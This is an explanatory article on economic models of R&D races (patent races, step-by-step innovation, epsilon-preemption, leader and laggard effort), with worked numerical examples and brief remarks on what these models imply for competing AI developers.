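# Do technology leaders pull further ahead? Patent-race and step-by-step innovation models, and what they imply for rival AI developers

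## What does it mean for a technology leader to pull further ahead?

In a technology race, rivals such as firms, laboratories or states spend on research to get ahead of one another, and the leader benefits from being ahead. Economists have built mathematical models of these races since the late 1970s, usually with two competing firms. Much of that work is about whether a firm's lead tends to grow or shrink.

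Two families of models seem to give conflicting answers. In patent-race models, firms compete for a prize that goes to whoever finishes first, and in many of them a small lead grows until the follower gives up. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader puts in more effort than the follower. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) says that races in these models usually begin with a short, intense battle, after which the winner finishes the project under little pressure from rivals. In the extreme case, which economists call epsilon-preemption, an arbitrarily small head start makes the rival drop out at once.

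In step-by-step innovation models, firms compete indefinitely, and a laggard must catch up with the leader before it can take the lead. In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000), laggards repeatedly catch up, so the industry keeps returning to a neck-and-neck state in which the two firms have equal technology.

This disagreement matters well beyond patents. If leads grow, the early part of a race decides the outcome, and a laggard has little reason to keep spending. The race stays close and the pressure to hurry continues if laggards keep catching up. *A Theory of Rivalry* (Rasmusen, 1989) lists wars, arms races and advertising as possible applications, and competition between AI developers is a newer one. Intuition is little help, the paper notes, because a lead might discourage the follower, make the leader smug, or make no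 difference.

### Two firms and a gap

Suppose two firms have equal ability. The gap *n* is the number of innovation steps by which the leader is ahead of the laggard, so the firms are neck and neck when the gap is zero. Each firm chooses its research effort, which determines its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it makes its next advance, given that it has not yet made it. A hazard rate of 0.5 per year means an average wait of two years and roughly a 39% chance of success within any one year.

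The faster a firm is already innovating, the more it costs to speed up further. Aghion and colleagues measure effort *x* by the hazard rate it produces and set its cost at β*x*²/2 per unit of time, where β is a constant. Doubling the hazard rate therefore quadruples the cost. Because the first bit of effort always costs little and marginal cost rises from there, both firms do research at the same time.

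Firms also discount the future at a rate *r*, so a profit next year counts for less than the same profit today. They look ahead, because the value of an advance depends on what the rival will do afterwards. Economists usually solve such a game by looking for a Markov perfect equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each firm has a plan that sets its effort for every possible state of the race, such as the gap between the firms. Each plan is a best reply to the other from every state, including states the race may never reach. Effort depends only on the current state, so a firm two steps ahead behaves the same whether it took that lead yesterday or ten years ago.

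Requiring firms to play a best reply from every state rules out empty threats. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues show in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* why this is needed. If a firm could commit to doing research no matter what, even a less experienced firm could scare the leader out of the race.

### What a position in the race is worth

To decide how hard to work, a firm has to know what each position in the race is worth. Economists calculate this with a Bellman equation, which treats a position like a financial asset. Its current profits plus the expected change in its value must provide the going rate of return.

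*What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?* (Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, 2013) describes a simple case in which a monopolist earns a steady profit until a newcomer makes a better product, and then earns nothing. Suppose the profit is 100 a year, the discount rate is 5%, and the hazard rate of being replaced is 0.2 per year. If the monopoly is worth *V*, the required annual return of 0.05*V* must equal the profit of 100 minus the expected loss of 0.2*V*, so *V* = 100/0.25 = 400. Without the threat of replacement, the same profit stream would be worth 2,000.

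In a race between two firms there is more to keep track of, since either of them may succeed and research costs money. In words:

return on the position's value = profit flow + own hazard rate × gain from own success − rival's hazard rate × loss from the rival's success − research cost

For a leader with a gap of *n* in the model of Aghion and colleagues, this becomes

*r* V(*n*) = π(*n*) + x(*n*) [V(*n*+1) − V(*n*)] − [x(−*n*) + *h*] [V(*n*) − V(0)] − β x(*n*)²/2

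Here V is the value of a position, π is the profit flow it brings, and −*n* marks the firm that is *n* steps behind. The ease of imitation, *h*, is the rate at which a laggard draws level by copying, without doing its own research. The loss term contains V(0) because in this model a single success brings the laggard level, however far behind it was.

Only two terms on the right depend on the leader's own choice of effort, the gain from success and the research cost. Raising *x* a little adds V(*n*+1) − V(*n*) in expected gain and β*x* in cost, and the firm stops where the two are equal:

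x(*n*) = [V(*n*+1) − V(*n*)] / β

The laggard's rule has the same form, with V(0) − V(−*n*) as the gain. The firm with more to gain from its next success therefore invests more. But the values depend on how hard both firms will work at every later gap, so all the equations have to be solved together.

### Three senses of pulling ahead

"Pulling further ahead" can mean that the leader invests more in research, that its lead is likely to widen, or that it stays in front. Economists have often treated these as the same thing. Rasmusen takes two terms from the economist John Vickers: increasing dominance, in which the leader tries harder and tends to remain the leader, and action-reaction, in which the follower tries harder and the lead tends to alternate. Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, treat "does the leader work harder?" and "does the gap increase?"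 as a single question. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, uses increasing dominance to mean that the lead is expected to grow, regardless of which firm spends more.

Doraszelski, who complains about the confusion, defines both terms by investment alone. Increasing dominance means that the leader invests more in research than the laggard, and action-reaction means that the laggard invests more. This convention is more useful because it leaves open the other two questions, whose answers also depend on what happens when a laggard succeeds.

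The answers can differ widely, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose both firms face the same research costs and there is no imitation, so the firm that spends more has the higher hazard rate. Suppose also that, as long as one firm is ahead, the hazard rates don't change with the size of the gap.

| Gap now, and the effect of a laggard's success | Hazard rates per year (leader, laggard) | Who invests more | Expected change in the gap, per year | When the laggard draws level or passes |
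|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps; closes one step | 0.6, 0.4 | Leader | +0.2 | Never, with a chance of about 70% |
| 3 steps; draws level in one jump | 0.6, 0.4 | Leader | −0.6 | After 2.5 years on average |
| 10 steps; closes one step | 0.4, 0.5 | Laggard | −0.1 | After 100 years on average |
| 1 step; leapfrogs to one step ahead | 0.6, 0.4 | Leader | +0.6 | After 2.5 years on average |

Spending is identical in the first two rows, but in the second a laggard's success closes three steps at once. The expected change is therefore 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, and the gap tends to shrink even though the leader outspends its rival. In the third row the laggard works harder and is gaining, but the leader can still expect to stay ahead for a century. The last row has leapfrogging, where the firm that is behind takes the lead without first spending time level with its rival. The gap is expected to widen,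 but the lead changes hands every few years. Imitation would also make spending a poor guide to whether the gap grows or shrinks, because it raises the laggard's chance of drawing level without requiring it to do any research.

Cabral's model also separates investment from the gap between firms, by giving both the same fixed research budget. Each firm chooses only which of two research paths to spend it on, one slightly more promising than the other. If both firms take the same path, they succeed or fail together, so the gap cannot change. If they take different paths, their successes are independent.

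A leader that is far enough ahead would lose more if the laggard gained a step than it would gain from a longer lead, so it wants to copy the laggard's choice. The laggard wants to choose differently, because it can only catch up that way. In equilibrium both firms choose between the two paths at random, but the leader picks the better one more often. If the leader and the laggard pick the better path with probabilities *p* and *q*, and the better and worse paths succeed with probabilities *a* and *b*, the gap grows on average by (*p* − *q*)(*a* − *b*) steps per period.

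In this example, the gap widens even though both firms spend the same amount. The drift is slight because Cabral's result requires two paths of nearly equal promise, which makes both factors small. If one path is much better, both firms take it and the gap does not change. The example still shows that we cannot tell from research budgets alone whether a leader is pulling away.

### Races that end and races that do not

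The two families of models also differ in what the firms are racing for. In a finish-line race, the first firm to finish takes the only prize, and the race ends. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), for example, has two players competing for an indivisible prize. Firms in such a race have only costs until one of them wins, and the loser gets nothing, so quitting is attractive to a laggard that expects to lose.

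In an endless race, no firm wins for good. Firms can earn profits at every stage, and the reward for an advance is a higher profit flow until the next change. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, each step cuts the labour a firm needs per unit of output, by about 12% with the step size they use for illustration. Profits depend on the two firms' relative costs. When customers see the two products as identical, a firm that is level or behind earns nothing, and the leader keeps as profit a share of customers' spending equal to its cost advantage: 12% with a lead of one step, 47% with five, and 72% with ten. When the products differ somewhat, the laggard earns a profit too.

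In an endless race of this kind, only the gap between the firms matters. If there is a finish line, each firm's effort depends on how many steps both firms have left, since a three-step lead means something different when the leader has one step to go than when it has fifty. Rasmusen's model also allows mixed cases, with a benefit in every period and a final "balloon" benefit, and includes a pure prize and pure running profits as special cases.

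Whether the race has a finish line explains only part of the disagreement between the two families of models. Cabral's game never ends and has payoffs in every period, yet the leader's expected lead still grows. Without a finish line, a laggard has a reason to keep competing, but whether it catches up also depends on other assumptions.

### Races without memory

The earliest formal patent-race models, from about 1979 to 1982, can't be used to determine whether a leader pulls further ahead. They were built to study how the number of competitors affects the amount of research. In Loury's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979), each firm makes one investment at the start, which buys it a random completion date, and the first firm to finish takes the prize. Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure And Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980) kept the race but had firms pay for research continuously until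 one succeeded. This change reversed one of Loury's main results, so that each firm invests more when it has more rivals, rather than less.

Both rely on the exponential distribution for the completion date, which is memoryless. With a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of still having no success after a time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). If a firm has already worked for a time *s* without success, its chance of going a further *t* without it is e^(−λ(*s*+*t*)) / e^(−λ*s*), which is again e^(−λ*t*). The time already spent therefore doesn't change the firm's chance of success from then on, just as years of losing lottery tickets don't improve the odds of today's ticket.

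If one firm has been working for ten years and a rival started this morning, but both have a hazard rate of 0.2 per year, each expects to wait another five years. A firm's chance of winning is its own hazard rate divided by the sum of all the firms' hazard rates, so each has a chance of one half, and the older project is not ahead in any sense.

*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) lets firms adjust their effort over time. Firms also accumulate a stock labeled knowledge, and they can base their effort on how much each firm has. But every increment of knowledge is equally likely to bring success, so a firm's hazard rate depends only on how fast it is currently adding to its stock. In equilibrium, effort rises over time, but it depends only on the date and is the same for every firm. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that games of this type are not really races, because no firm can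 pull ahead.

A firm can be ahead only if its past research improves its current prospects. One way to model this is to let experience raise the hazard rate directly. Doraszelski's formula adds a term for current effort to a term for accumulated knowledge, and the memoryless race is the special case in which the second term is zero. The more common approach is to divide the project into steps. Each step is memoryless, so a firm that has spent a long time on a step is no better placed to finish it than one that has just begun. But firms keep the steps they have completed, and the gap between two firms is the difference in how many each has finished.

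## How can a small head start decide a patent race?

Economists first found epsilon-preemption, in which a tiny lead ends the race, in models that left out chance. Fudenberg and colleagues showed in 1983 that it can also happen when discovery depends on chance and the follower could easily have won.

### A race with room for one firm

In the simplest version of the model, each firm chooses only whether to continue or quit, and a firm that quits cannot return. A firm that continues pays a cost *c* per unit of time and gains experience, defined as the total time it has spent on research. More experience raises its hazard rate μ, the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery. If the patent is worth *V*, the firm's expected profit per unit of time is μ*V* − *c*. That profit is negative at first and turns positive once the firm has enough experience.

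The result holds only if research is profitable for a firm with no rivals but unprofitable for two newcomers that both continue until one succeeds.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the patent is worth 10, research costs 2 a year, and the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by 0.1 with each year of experience, with no discounting. A lone firm takes 3.96 years on average to succeed, so it expects to make 10 − 2 × 3.96, or about 2.1. If two firms start together and never quit, the first success comes after 2.8 years on average, and each firm has an even chance of winning. Each therefore expects 5 − 2 × 2.8, a loss of about 0.6.

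If one firm has a one-month head start, in equilibrium the follower never starts, even though it would still win about 49% of the time if both firms kept going.

### Why the follower quits at once

The reasoning works backwards from a later point in the race. For any amount of experience its rival might have, a firm has a break-even level of its own experience, above which it expects a profit even if the rival never quits. Both firms gain experience at the same speed, so the firm that started earlier passes its break-even level first.

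In the example, the leader breaks even when it has 3.7 months of experience and the follower has 2.7. From then on, the leader will stay in the race whatever the follower does. If both continued, the follower would still lose about 0.2 on average. It knows that the leader won't leave, so it quits then if it hasn't already.

Both firms can work this out in advance. Shortly before the leader breaks even, it knows that the follower is about to quit, so it stays in for the profitable monopoly that is days away. The follower knows that it will soon have to quit and that research until then would cost far more than its small chance of an early discovery is worth, so it does better to quit now. The same reasoning applies a day earlier, and each day before that, back to when the follower would have begun.

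The follower could get lucky and make the discovery first, but it cannot overtake the leader in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues use the word "leapfrogging" only for overtaking in experience. A follower with an almost even chance of winning drops out because the leader's prospects are slightly better at every moment, so the follower is always the one that can't expect to profit from continuing.

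This result depends on the cost of research and on how much experience the firms already have. If research in the example cost 1.5 a year instead of 2, two newcomers could each expect a profit of about 0.8. Both would stay, and the head start would only slightly improve the leader's chance of winning. A follower that is a month behind would also stay if it already had more than 4.2 months of experience, because it would have passed its own break-even point. The tiny lead is decisive only near the start, when neither firm has invested enough to make staying worthwhile against a rival that won't quit.

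### A breakthrough can change the leader

Competition returns if the follower has a way to overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues make this possible by splitting the project into two stages. A firm must make a preliminary invention, such as working out the basic concept, before it can work on a patentable design. Everyone learns immediately when a firm completes the first stage.

Suppose experience raises a firm's hazard rate in the first stage but not in the second. The firm with less experience is behind, but if it makes the preliminary invention first, it jumps ahead, and the former leader may quit. This possibility can keep the follower in the race even when both firms would lose money if neither ever quit. Depending on the costs and hazard rates, the follower may still drop out at the start, give up after a certain time, or stay until the leader makes the breakthrough.

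An early breakthrough can be worth more to the follower than a late one, because early on the other firm has little first-stage experience and quits when it falls behind. Later, the other firm may have enough experience to carry on, and the follower then faces a serious competitor in the second stage.

The arithmetic is easiest when hazard rates are constant within each stage, so that a firm is ahead only once it has made the preliminary invention. Take a prize of 10, a discount rate of 0.05, and a second stage with a hazard rate of 0.2 and a cost of 1 a year. A lone firm in the second stage has a position worth *M*, where

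0.05*M* = 0.2(10 − *M*) − 1, so *M* = 1/0.25 = 4.

If both firms reach the second stage, each also faces a hazard rate of 0.2 of losing everything to its rival. The value *W* of each position is then

0.05*W* = 0.2(10 − *W*) − 0.2*W* − 1, so *W* = 1/0.45 ≈ 2.22.

Suppose research on the first stage costs a firm 0.8 a year and succeeds at a hazard rate of 0.3 a year. If the firm that loses the first stage will quit, winning it is worth 4. The expected return on research is then 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 a year, which exceeds the cost, so both firms compete. Once one firm has made the preliminary invention, the other can only hope to join it in the second stage, a position worth 2.22. Its expected return falls to 0.3 × 2.22 ≈ 0.67 a year, which is less than the cost, so it quits.

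| | First-stage cost of 0.8 | First-stage cost of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return per year for the firm left in stage one | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| What that firm does | Quits | Stays in |
| Value of having made the preliminary invention alone | 4 | 3.03 |
| Value of the race to each firm at the start | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The firm left behind would have a 30% chance of winning the patent if it stayed. Staying is worthwhile at a cost of 0.5 a year but not at 0.8. At the higher cost, the race is therefore open at first and becomes a monopoly after the breakthrough. Here a firm needs a substantial lead to drive its rival out, which it can gain only by succeeding at something difficult.

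At the higher cost, each firm would still make a small profit of about 0.06 if neither quit. The firm that is behind does better by quitting, because it compares only the costs and gains still to come. Its quitting also prevents wasted research, so the race is worth 0.62 to each firm at the start.

### Catching up before the leader notices

A follower can also get ahead by speeding up before its rival notices. Fudenberg and colleagues show this with a race in which research involves no luck and the first firm to complete a fixed number of steps wins. In each period, a firm can stop, take one step at a modest cost, or take two at more than twice that cost. It knows what its rival did in earlier periods, but not what it is doing now.

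Suppose the prize is 20, a single step costs 1 and a sprint costs 3. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. If both arrive in the same period, the firm with more total steps wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

In the only equilibrium, both firms randomise. If the leader were certain to save money by taking a single step, the follower would sprint, force a tie and gain 10 on average for a cost of 3. If the leader were certain to sprint, the follower would have no hope and would quit, so the leader could have saved money by taking a single step. The leader sprints with a probability of 70%, which gives a follower that sprints a 30% chance of a tie, just enough to justify the cost. The follower quits with a probability of 80% and otherwise sprints.

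A follower two steps behind gives up. Even if it sprints while the leader takes a single step, it will still be one step behind, a position that in this model is worth nothing on average. Firms that are level a short way from the finish both sprint. In a longer race, the opening fight between two equal firms uses up, on average, the profit the winner will make.

The more ground a follower can make up before the leader reacts, the further behind it can be and still compete. Suppose a firm advances one unit a year at the cheaper pace and two when sprinting. If the leader learns of a sprint a year late, a follower one unit behind may still compete. With a six-month delay, the follower can be at most half a unit behind, and with a one-month delay, a twelfth of a unit. As the delay approaches zero, so does the lead needed to end the race, and epsilon-preemption returns. A leader that sees every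 sprint as it happens can match it and stay ahead, so the follower would pay for the extra speed without gaining ground.

Fudenberg and colleagues caution that a follower, as well as the leader, can expect to profit if research involves enough luck and there is a long enough delay.

A delay in noticing a rival's progress can help a follower catch up, but it can also give one of two evenly matched firms a lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) considers two firms that both hold their research to a fraction *g* of full speed. If one secretly accelerates to full speed and the other finds out after a time *L*, the first gains a lasting lead of *L*(1 − *g*). At half speed and with a six-month delay, that is three months of full-speed progress. The calculation is the same as for a follower catching up. Fudenberg, who co-wrote the 1983 paper, returned to the subject with AI developers in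 mind in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). That paper, written with Koh, finds that slow news of a rival's decision to stop can keep both firms racing.

Firms may also choose what to reveal. In the two-stage example with a cost of 0.8, the firm that makes the preliminary invention wants its rival to know, because its position is worth 4 if the rival quits and only about 3 if the rival continues without knowing. But an announcement might also help the rival. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lets firms hide an intermediate success and finds that none of them discloses it after a certain date. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) also studies races in which firms improve their innovations in private. Such secrecy matters for AI developers too, since their internal models can be ahead of their public ones.

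### When the firm closer to the finish loses

So far the two firms have differed only in how much research they have done. Harris and Vickers (1985) let them differ in other ways too. In their model, the firms take turns buying progress towards a finish line. Luck plays no part, and each firm sees its rival's last move before making its own. In this model, the winner often behaves exactly as it would if it had no rival.

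*Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne 2004) gives a simplified version that is easy enough to solve by hand. Both firms value the prize at between 6 and 7. On its turn, a firm can stay where it is, take one step at a cost of 1, or take two steps at a cost of 4. A firm with no rival would always take single steps.

If both firms are within two steps of the finish, whichever moves next finishes immediately and wins. If one firm is two steps away and the other is three, the nearer firm wins no matter whose turn it is. If the farther firm advanced, the nearer one would finish immediately, so the farther firm stays where it is and the nearer one moves to the finish one step at a time. If both firms are three or four steps away, the next to move gets within two steps and wins from there.

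A one-step lead thus decides the race at some distances from the finish but not at others. If one firm has three steps left and its rival has four, the rival still wins if it moves next. In *Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers (1985) uses "trigger zones" for positions where the winner depends on who moves next, and "safety zones" for positions where one firm wins regardless. If firms can respond to each other more quickly, and very fast research is expensive enough, the trigger zones shrink until almost every position is safe for one firm or the other. Faster reactions have the same effect in the race with observation delays.

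The losing firm doesn't move because of a threat that the winner never has to carry out. When both firms start three steps from the finish, the first to move spends only 3, taking one step at a time. But if its rival had responded to the first step with a step of its own, the first firm would have paid 4 to finish at once, for a total of 5. Osborne points out that a borrowing limit can therefore change the result even if the firm would never have exceeded it. If the first firm can spend only 3, it can afford three single steps but can't carry out the threat, so its rival can now finish first.

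The first firm's threat to keep racing remains credible even after it has spent a lot. From four steps away, it opens by taking two steps at a cost of 4. If the rival unexpectedly took two steps as well, the first firm would spend another 4 to win a prize worth less than 7. It would lose between 1 and 2 overall, but it would lose 4 if it gave up.

A firm that values the prize more can credibly threaten to spend more to win it. Suppose one firm in Osborne's race values the prize at between 4 and 5, less than its rival does. If both start four steps from the finish, the rival wins even if it moves second. If they valued the prize equally, the first to move would win.

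Vickers works out a more general example in which the firms can react almost instantly. If doubling a firm's speed quadruples its cost and both firms discount the future equally, his solution implies that firm A wins whenever

A's distance / B's distance < √(A's value of the prize / B's value of the prize),

provided the prize is worth A's effort in the first place. A firm that values the prize four times as highly as its rival can start almost twice as far from the finish and still win. Being able to do the same research at a quarter of the cost has the same effect. Patience helps as well, because a firm that discounts the future less is willing to start from further away. The firm with less research left to do is therefore not always the one that is ahead in the sense that matters.

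Vickers also studies an established firm that only wants to stop a newcomer from winning. It just has to stay close enough to the finish that it could block any attempt. This can deter even a newcomer that is closer to the finish, better at research and keener to win. Neither firm then does any research, so nobody makes the invention.

All of this assumes that each firm knows its rival's costs and how much the rival values the prize. Osborne suggests that a firm unsure of its rival's costs might keep going, at least until the rival's behaviour gives it a better idea of them. Real followers do sometimes keep competing. Doraszelski cites the race to sequence the human genome, which Celera Genomics joined as the underdog in 1998. The Human Genome Project sped up and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, while Celera completed a draft in 2000. The case shows that a head start need not settle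 a race, but it is a poor test of these models. The Human Genome Project ran largely on public money and did not have to earn back its costs, so Celera had little reason to expect either side to quit. Progress on both sides was also far less predictable than in a race without luck.

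## Does the leader still work harder when progress is uncertain?

When luck helps decide who makes the next advance, a laggard can hope to catch up, so a tiny lead need not end the race. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, published two years after their model of a race without luck, Harris and Vickers found that the leader still works harder than the laggard, and that both work harder as the gap narrows.

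### Two ways of keeping score

Their main model is a tug-of-war. Each success moves a single marker one step towards the firm that achieved it, so one firm's progress undoes the other's. A firm wins once it is a set number of successes ahead. A tennis game at deuce works this way, because a player must get two points ahead to win.

In their other model, each firm has its own stages to complete and keeps whatever it has finished. The first to complete them all wins, just as the first tennis player to take the required number of sets wins the match.

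The tug-of-war is easier to analyse because the firms need to know only the gap between them, but Harris and Vickers did not solve it for every case. Karagözoğlu, Sağlam and Turan (2020), in *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War*, solve a version in which a firm's chance of winning the next step equals its share of the two firms' total effort. In their version, doubling a firm's effort quadruples the cost of that effort, and firms do not discount the future.

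According to their formula, a firm one step ahead exerts 1.57 times as much effort as its rival. The ratio is 2.5 with a two-step lead and 4 with a three-step lead. The laggard's chance of winning the next step is therefore 39% when it is one step behind, 29% at two and 20% at three. These ratios are the same whether a firm needs a lead of five steps or fifty to win. Total effort falls as either firm gets closer to victory, but the laggard never stops trying.

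The result depends on luck affecting each step. Karagözoğlu and colleagues contrast it with an earlier tug-of-war model by Konrad and Kovenock, in which the firm that spends more on a step always wins it. In that model, both firms compete hard over the first step and then spend nothing, so the winner of the first step collects the prize unopposed.

For the race with separate stages, Harris and Vickers obtained the same two results only under certain conditions. A two-step race of this kind is short enough to solve by hand.

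### A race of two steps

Suppose each firm needs two successes to win a prize of 1, and the loser gets nothing. A firm chooses its hazard rate *x* and pays *x*²/2 per unit of time. With no discounting and no profits along the way, those two terms drop out of the Bellman equation, and a firm's best hazard rate equals its gain from success. We can solve the model by working backwards from the end of the race.

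If both firms have one step left, let *V* be the value of each position. A success gains a firm 1 − *V*, so both choose *x* = 1 − *V*, and

0 = *x*(1 − *V*) − *xV* − *x*²/2.

Since 1 − *V* = *x*, this simplifies to *V* = *x*/2, so *x* = 2/3 and *V* = 1/3. An even chance of winning 1 would be worth 1/2, so each firm expects to spend 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 competing.

Now suppose the leader has one step left and the laggard has two. A success wins the leader the prize, but it only draws the laggard level, in a position worth 1/3. If the leader's position is worth *L* and the laggard's is worth *F*, the leader chooses *x* = 1 − *L* and the laggard chooses *y* = 1/3 − *F*. The two Bellman equations then become

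*x*²/2 = *y*(*L* − 1/3) and *y*²/2 = *xF*.

The solution is *x* ≈ 0.379 and *y* ≈ 0.251, with *L* ≈ 0.621 and *F* ≈ 0.083. The leader works about 50% harder than the laggard, and its effort costs more than twice as much.

If both firms have two steps left, the first to succeed moves to a position worth 0.621 and leaves its rival in one worth 0.083. Each firm's effort is two-thirds of the difference between these two values, or 0.359. The same two-thirds rule applies with one step left, when the difference is 1. The last row of the table adds the case where the leader has one step left and the laggard has three.

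| Steps left (leader, laggard) | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Value to leader | Value to laggard | Laggard's chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 (level) | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.262 | 50% |
| 1, 1 (level) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 0.379 | 0.251 | 0.621 | 0.083 | 20% |
| 1, 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 | 0.830 | 0.014 | 6% |

Winning the first step raises a firm's chance of winning the prize from 50% to 80%. Most of this increase comes from having fewer steps left. If both firms kept working equally hard, the leader would still win 75% of the time, because the laggard would need two successes in a row. The other five percentage points come from the laggard becoming discouraged and working less hard than the leader.

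How hard the firms work depends on how close they are to the finish as well as on the gap between them. If the leader stays where it is, its effort rises as the laggard catches up. For a leader one step from the finish, effort goes from 0.170 to 0.379 to 0.667. But two level firms with two steps to go exert only 0.359 each, slightly less than the 0.379 exerted by a leader that is one step ahead and one step from the finish.

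### Why the laggard holds back

Rasmusen argues that the leader works harder because its success avoids a costly contest on equal terms, while the laggard's success brings one on. In the example, the cost of that contest explains the whole difference in effort. If a coin toss settled the race as soon as both firms had one step left, being level would be worth 1/2 to each firm instead of 1/3, and the leader and laggard would both exert 0.333 beforehand. A costly contest makes being level worth less, so the laggard has less to gain from catching up and the leader has more to lose from being caught.

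Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, also found that the leader spends more, but they emphasised how close it is to the finish. Even a firm with no rival works harder as it gets closer, because a success that brings the prize is worth more than one that only brings it nearer. Doraszelski calls this the pure progress effect. The two-step race lacks this effect because it has no discounting, so a firm with no rival has no reason to hurry. Discounting would give the leader a second reason to work harder than the laggard. At a discount rate of 5%, a firm with no rival would exert an effort of 0.22 with two steps left and 0.27 with one.

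The laggard in the table never quits because the first bit of effort costs almost nothing, but a fixed running cost can make it quit. If staying in the race cost each firm 0.01 per unit of time, a laggard with two steps left would continue against a leader with one, but a laggard with three steps left would quit. Lippman and McCardle (1987), in *Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning*, find this pattern in a race where firms learn at random speeds. When the firms are identical, the laggard drops out once the lead is large enough, and the leader never does. If one firm values the invention more or is better at research, the leader may quit instead.

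In these models, luck weakens epsilon-preemption but does not remove the leader's incentive to work harder. The models assume that only the final prize matters. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, find that a laggard far behind often catches up if each step carries its own prize. The prediction that leaders work harder is also uncertain in practice. In a laboratory test of Harris and Vickers's model, leaders did not invest more than laggards that were fairly close behind.

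### When past research keeps paying off

In Doraszelski's model, a firm's past research improves its chances even if it hasn't completed a step, and in many cases the laggard then works harder than the leader. Doraszelski built the model partly because real laggards often fight back. For example, after Transmeta unveiled a low-power chip in 2000, Intel promised to match it in the first half of 2001.

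In this model each firm has a stock of knowledge *z*. Current effort *u* adds to the stock, and a fraction δ of it disappears per unit of time, for instance because experienced staff leave:

change in *z* per unit of time = *u* − δ*z*.

The firm's hazard rate is

*h* = λ*u* + γ*z*^ψ,

where λ measures the contribution of current effort and γ that of past effort. If ψ = 1, every unit of knowledge adds the same amount to the hazard rate. If ψ = 2, there are increasing returns, and doubling the stock quadruples its contribution. The first firm to make the discovery wins, and the loser may get a smaller payoff from imitating it.

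Doraszelski suggests that the stock *z* could be the number of experiments in progress at a laboratory that grows bacteria. Cultures take time to grow, so the laboratory could make the discovery this month with cultures it started months ago, even if it starts no new ones.

A firm with a large stock of knowledge has a good chance of winning without much further effort, so it can save money by slowing down. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect. It opposes the pure progress effect, which makes a firm speed up as it advances.

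The pure knowledge effect can make the laggard work harder than the leader, as a small change to the two-step race shows. Suppose both firms have one step left, but the leader's past research adds a fixed 0.5 to its hazard rate. In equilibrium, the leader's effort is 0.495 and the laggard's is 0.731. The leader has less to gain from winning because its position is already worth 0.505, compared with 0.269 for the laggard. Winning would therefore add 0.495 for the leader and 0.731 for the laggard. The laggard spends more than twice as much as the leader but still wins only 42% of the time.

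Here a single success wins the laggard the whole prize, however far behind it was, whereas in the race with separate steps a success only brought it level. But this difference doesn't fully explain why the laggard invests more. In Doraszelski's model with ψ = 1, it does so even when current effort has no immediate chance of success (λ = 0). Its research then helps only by adding to its stock of knowledge, and extra knowledge is worth more to a firm that has little.

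The full model has no exact formula for its solution, because both stocks keep changing and each firm responds to both. Doraszelski therefore approximated the value of each position with polynomials and solved the model numerically for 1,458 combinations of parameters, half with ψ = 1 and half with ψ = 2. Doraszelski set aside the 3% in which the approximation was too inaccurate, and fewer than 1% that contradicted some of the results, attributing the contradictions to numerical errors. The findings are patterns across many examples, and other parameters could produce exceptions.

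With ψ = 1, the laggard always invested more than the leader, and the gap in knowledge always shrank. With increasing returns, the laggard may invest less at first, because a firm with little knowledge gets a smaller boost from adding to it than the leader does. With ψ = 2, the laggard invested more from every unequal starting point in only 13% of the combinations. In one example, with an expected race of about three years, the laggard is certain to invest more once the two firms' combined knowledge passes about 60% of its long-run level.

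Yet in 68% of those combinations, the gap in knowledge shrank from every unequal starting point. The laggard can catch up even while investing less, because the leader has more knowledge and so loses more of it each year. If a fifth of each firm's knowledge disappears annually, a firm with a stock of 1 loses 0.2, while a firm with a stock of 0.5 loses 0.1.

Catching up in knowledge may not be enough to win. In an example with ψ = 1, the leader starts with one and a half times the long-run stock of knowledge and the laggard starts with none. The laggard invests more throughout and keeps narrowing the gap, but it wins only 28% of the time. If the discovery came right at the start, the laggard would have a 14% chance of being the winner. The leader can slow down because it loses little of its advantage by doing so.

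In Doraszelski's model, a laggard may speed up when the leader advances. Falling further behind discourages a laggard in a race with separate steps, but in this model the leader's progress also means that the race will probably end soon, so the laggard would have to keep up a high level of effort for only a short time. It is more likely to speed up if it already has a lot of knowledge or if the prize is large.

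These results depend partly on how the formula combines past and current research. It adds the two, so a firm with enough knowledge could win without doing any more research. Doraszelski acknowledges that multiplying them instead, so that past research is useless without current effort, would tend to favour increasing dominance.

In the one-step example, the leader works harder than the laggard if its knowledge doubles the hazard rate it gets from each unit of effort, instead of adding 0.5. The leader then exerts 0.935 and the laggard 0.820. The leader still has less to gain from winning, but the doubled productivity of its effort more than makes up for that. So in any real race, it matters whether past research mainly produces results by itself, as with experiments already under way, or mainly makes new research more productive.

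### Does a laggard gain by taking risks?

A laggard can also change its research method. Suppose a safe method gains one step a year, while a risky one has a 20% chance of gaining four steps and otherwise gains none, for an average of 0.8 steps. If a firm is two steps behind a leader that uses the safe method, it will still be two steps behind after a year if it does the same. With the risky method, it has a 20% chance of being one step ahead and an 80% chance of being three behind. The expected gap grows to 2.2 steps, but the laggard now has a chance of taking the lead.

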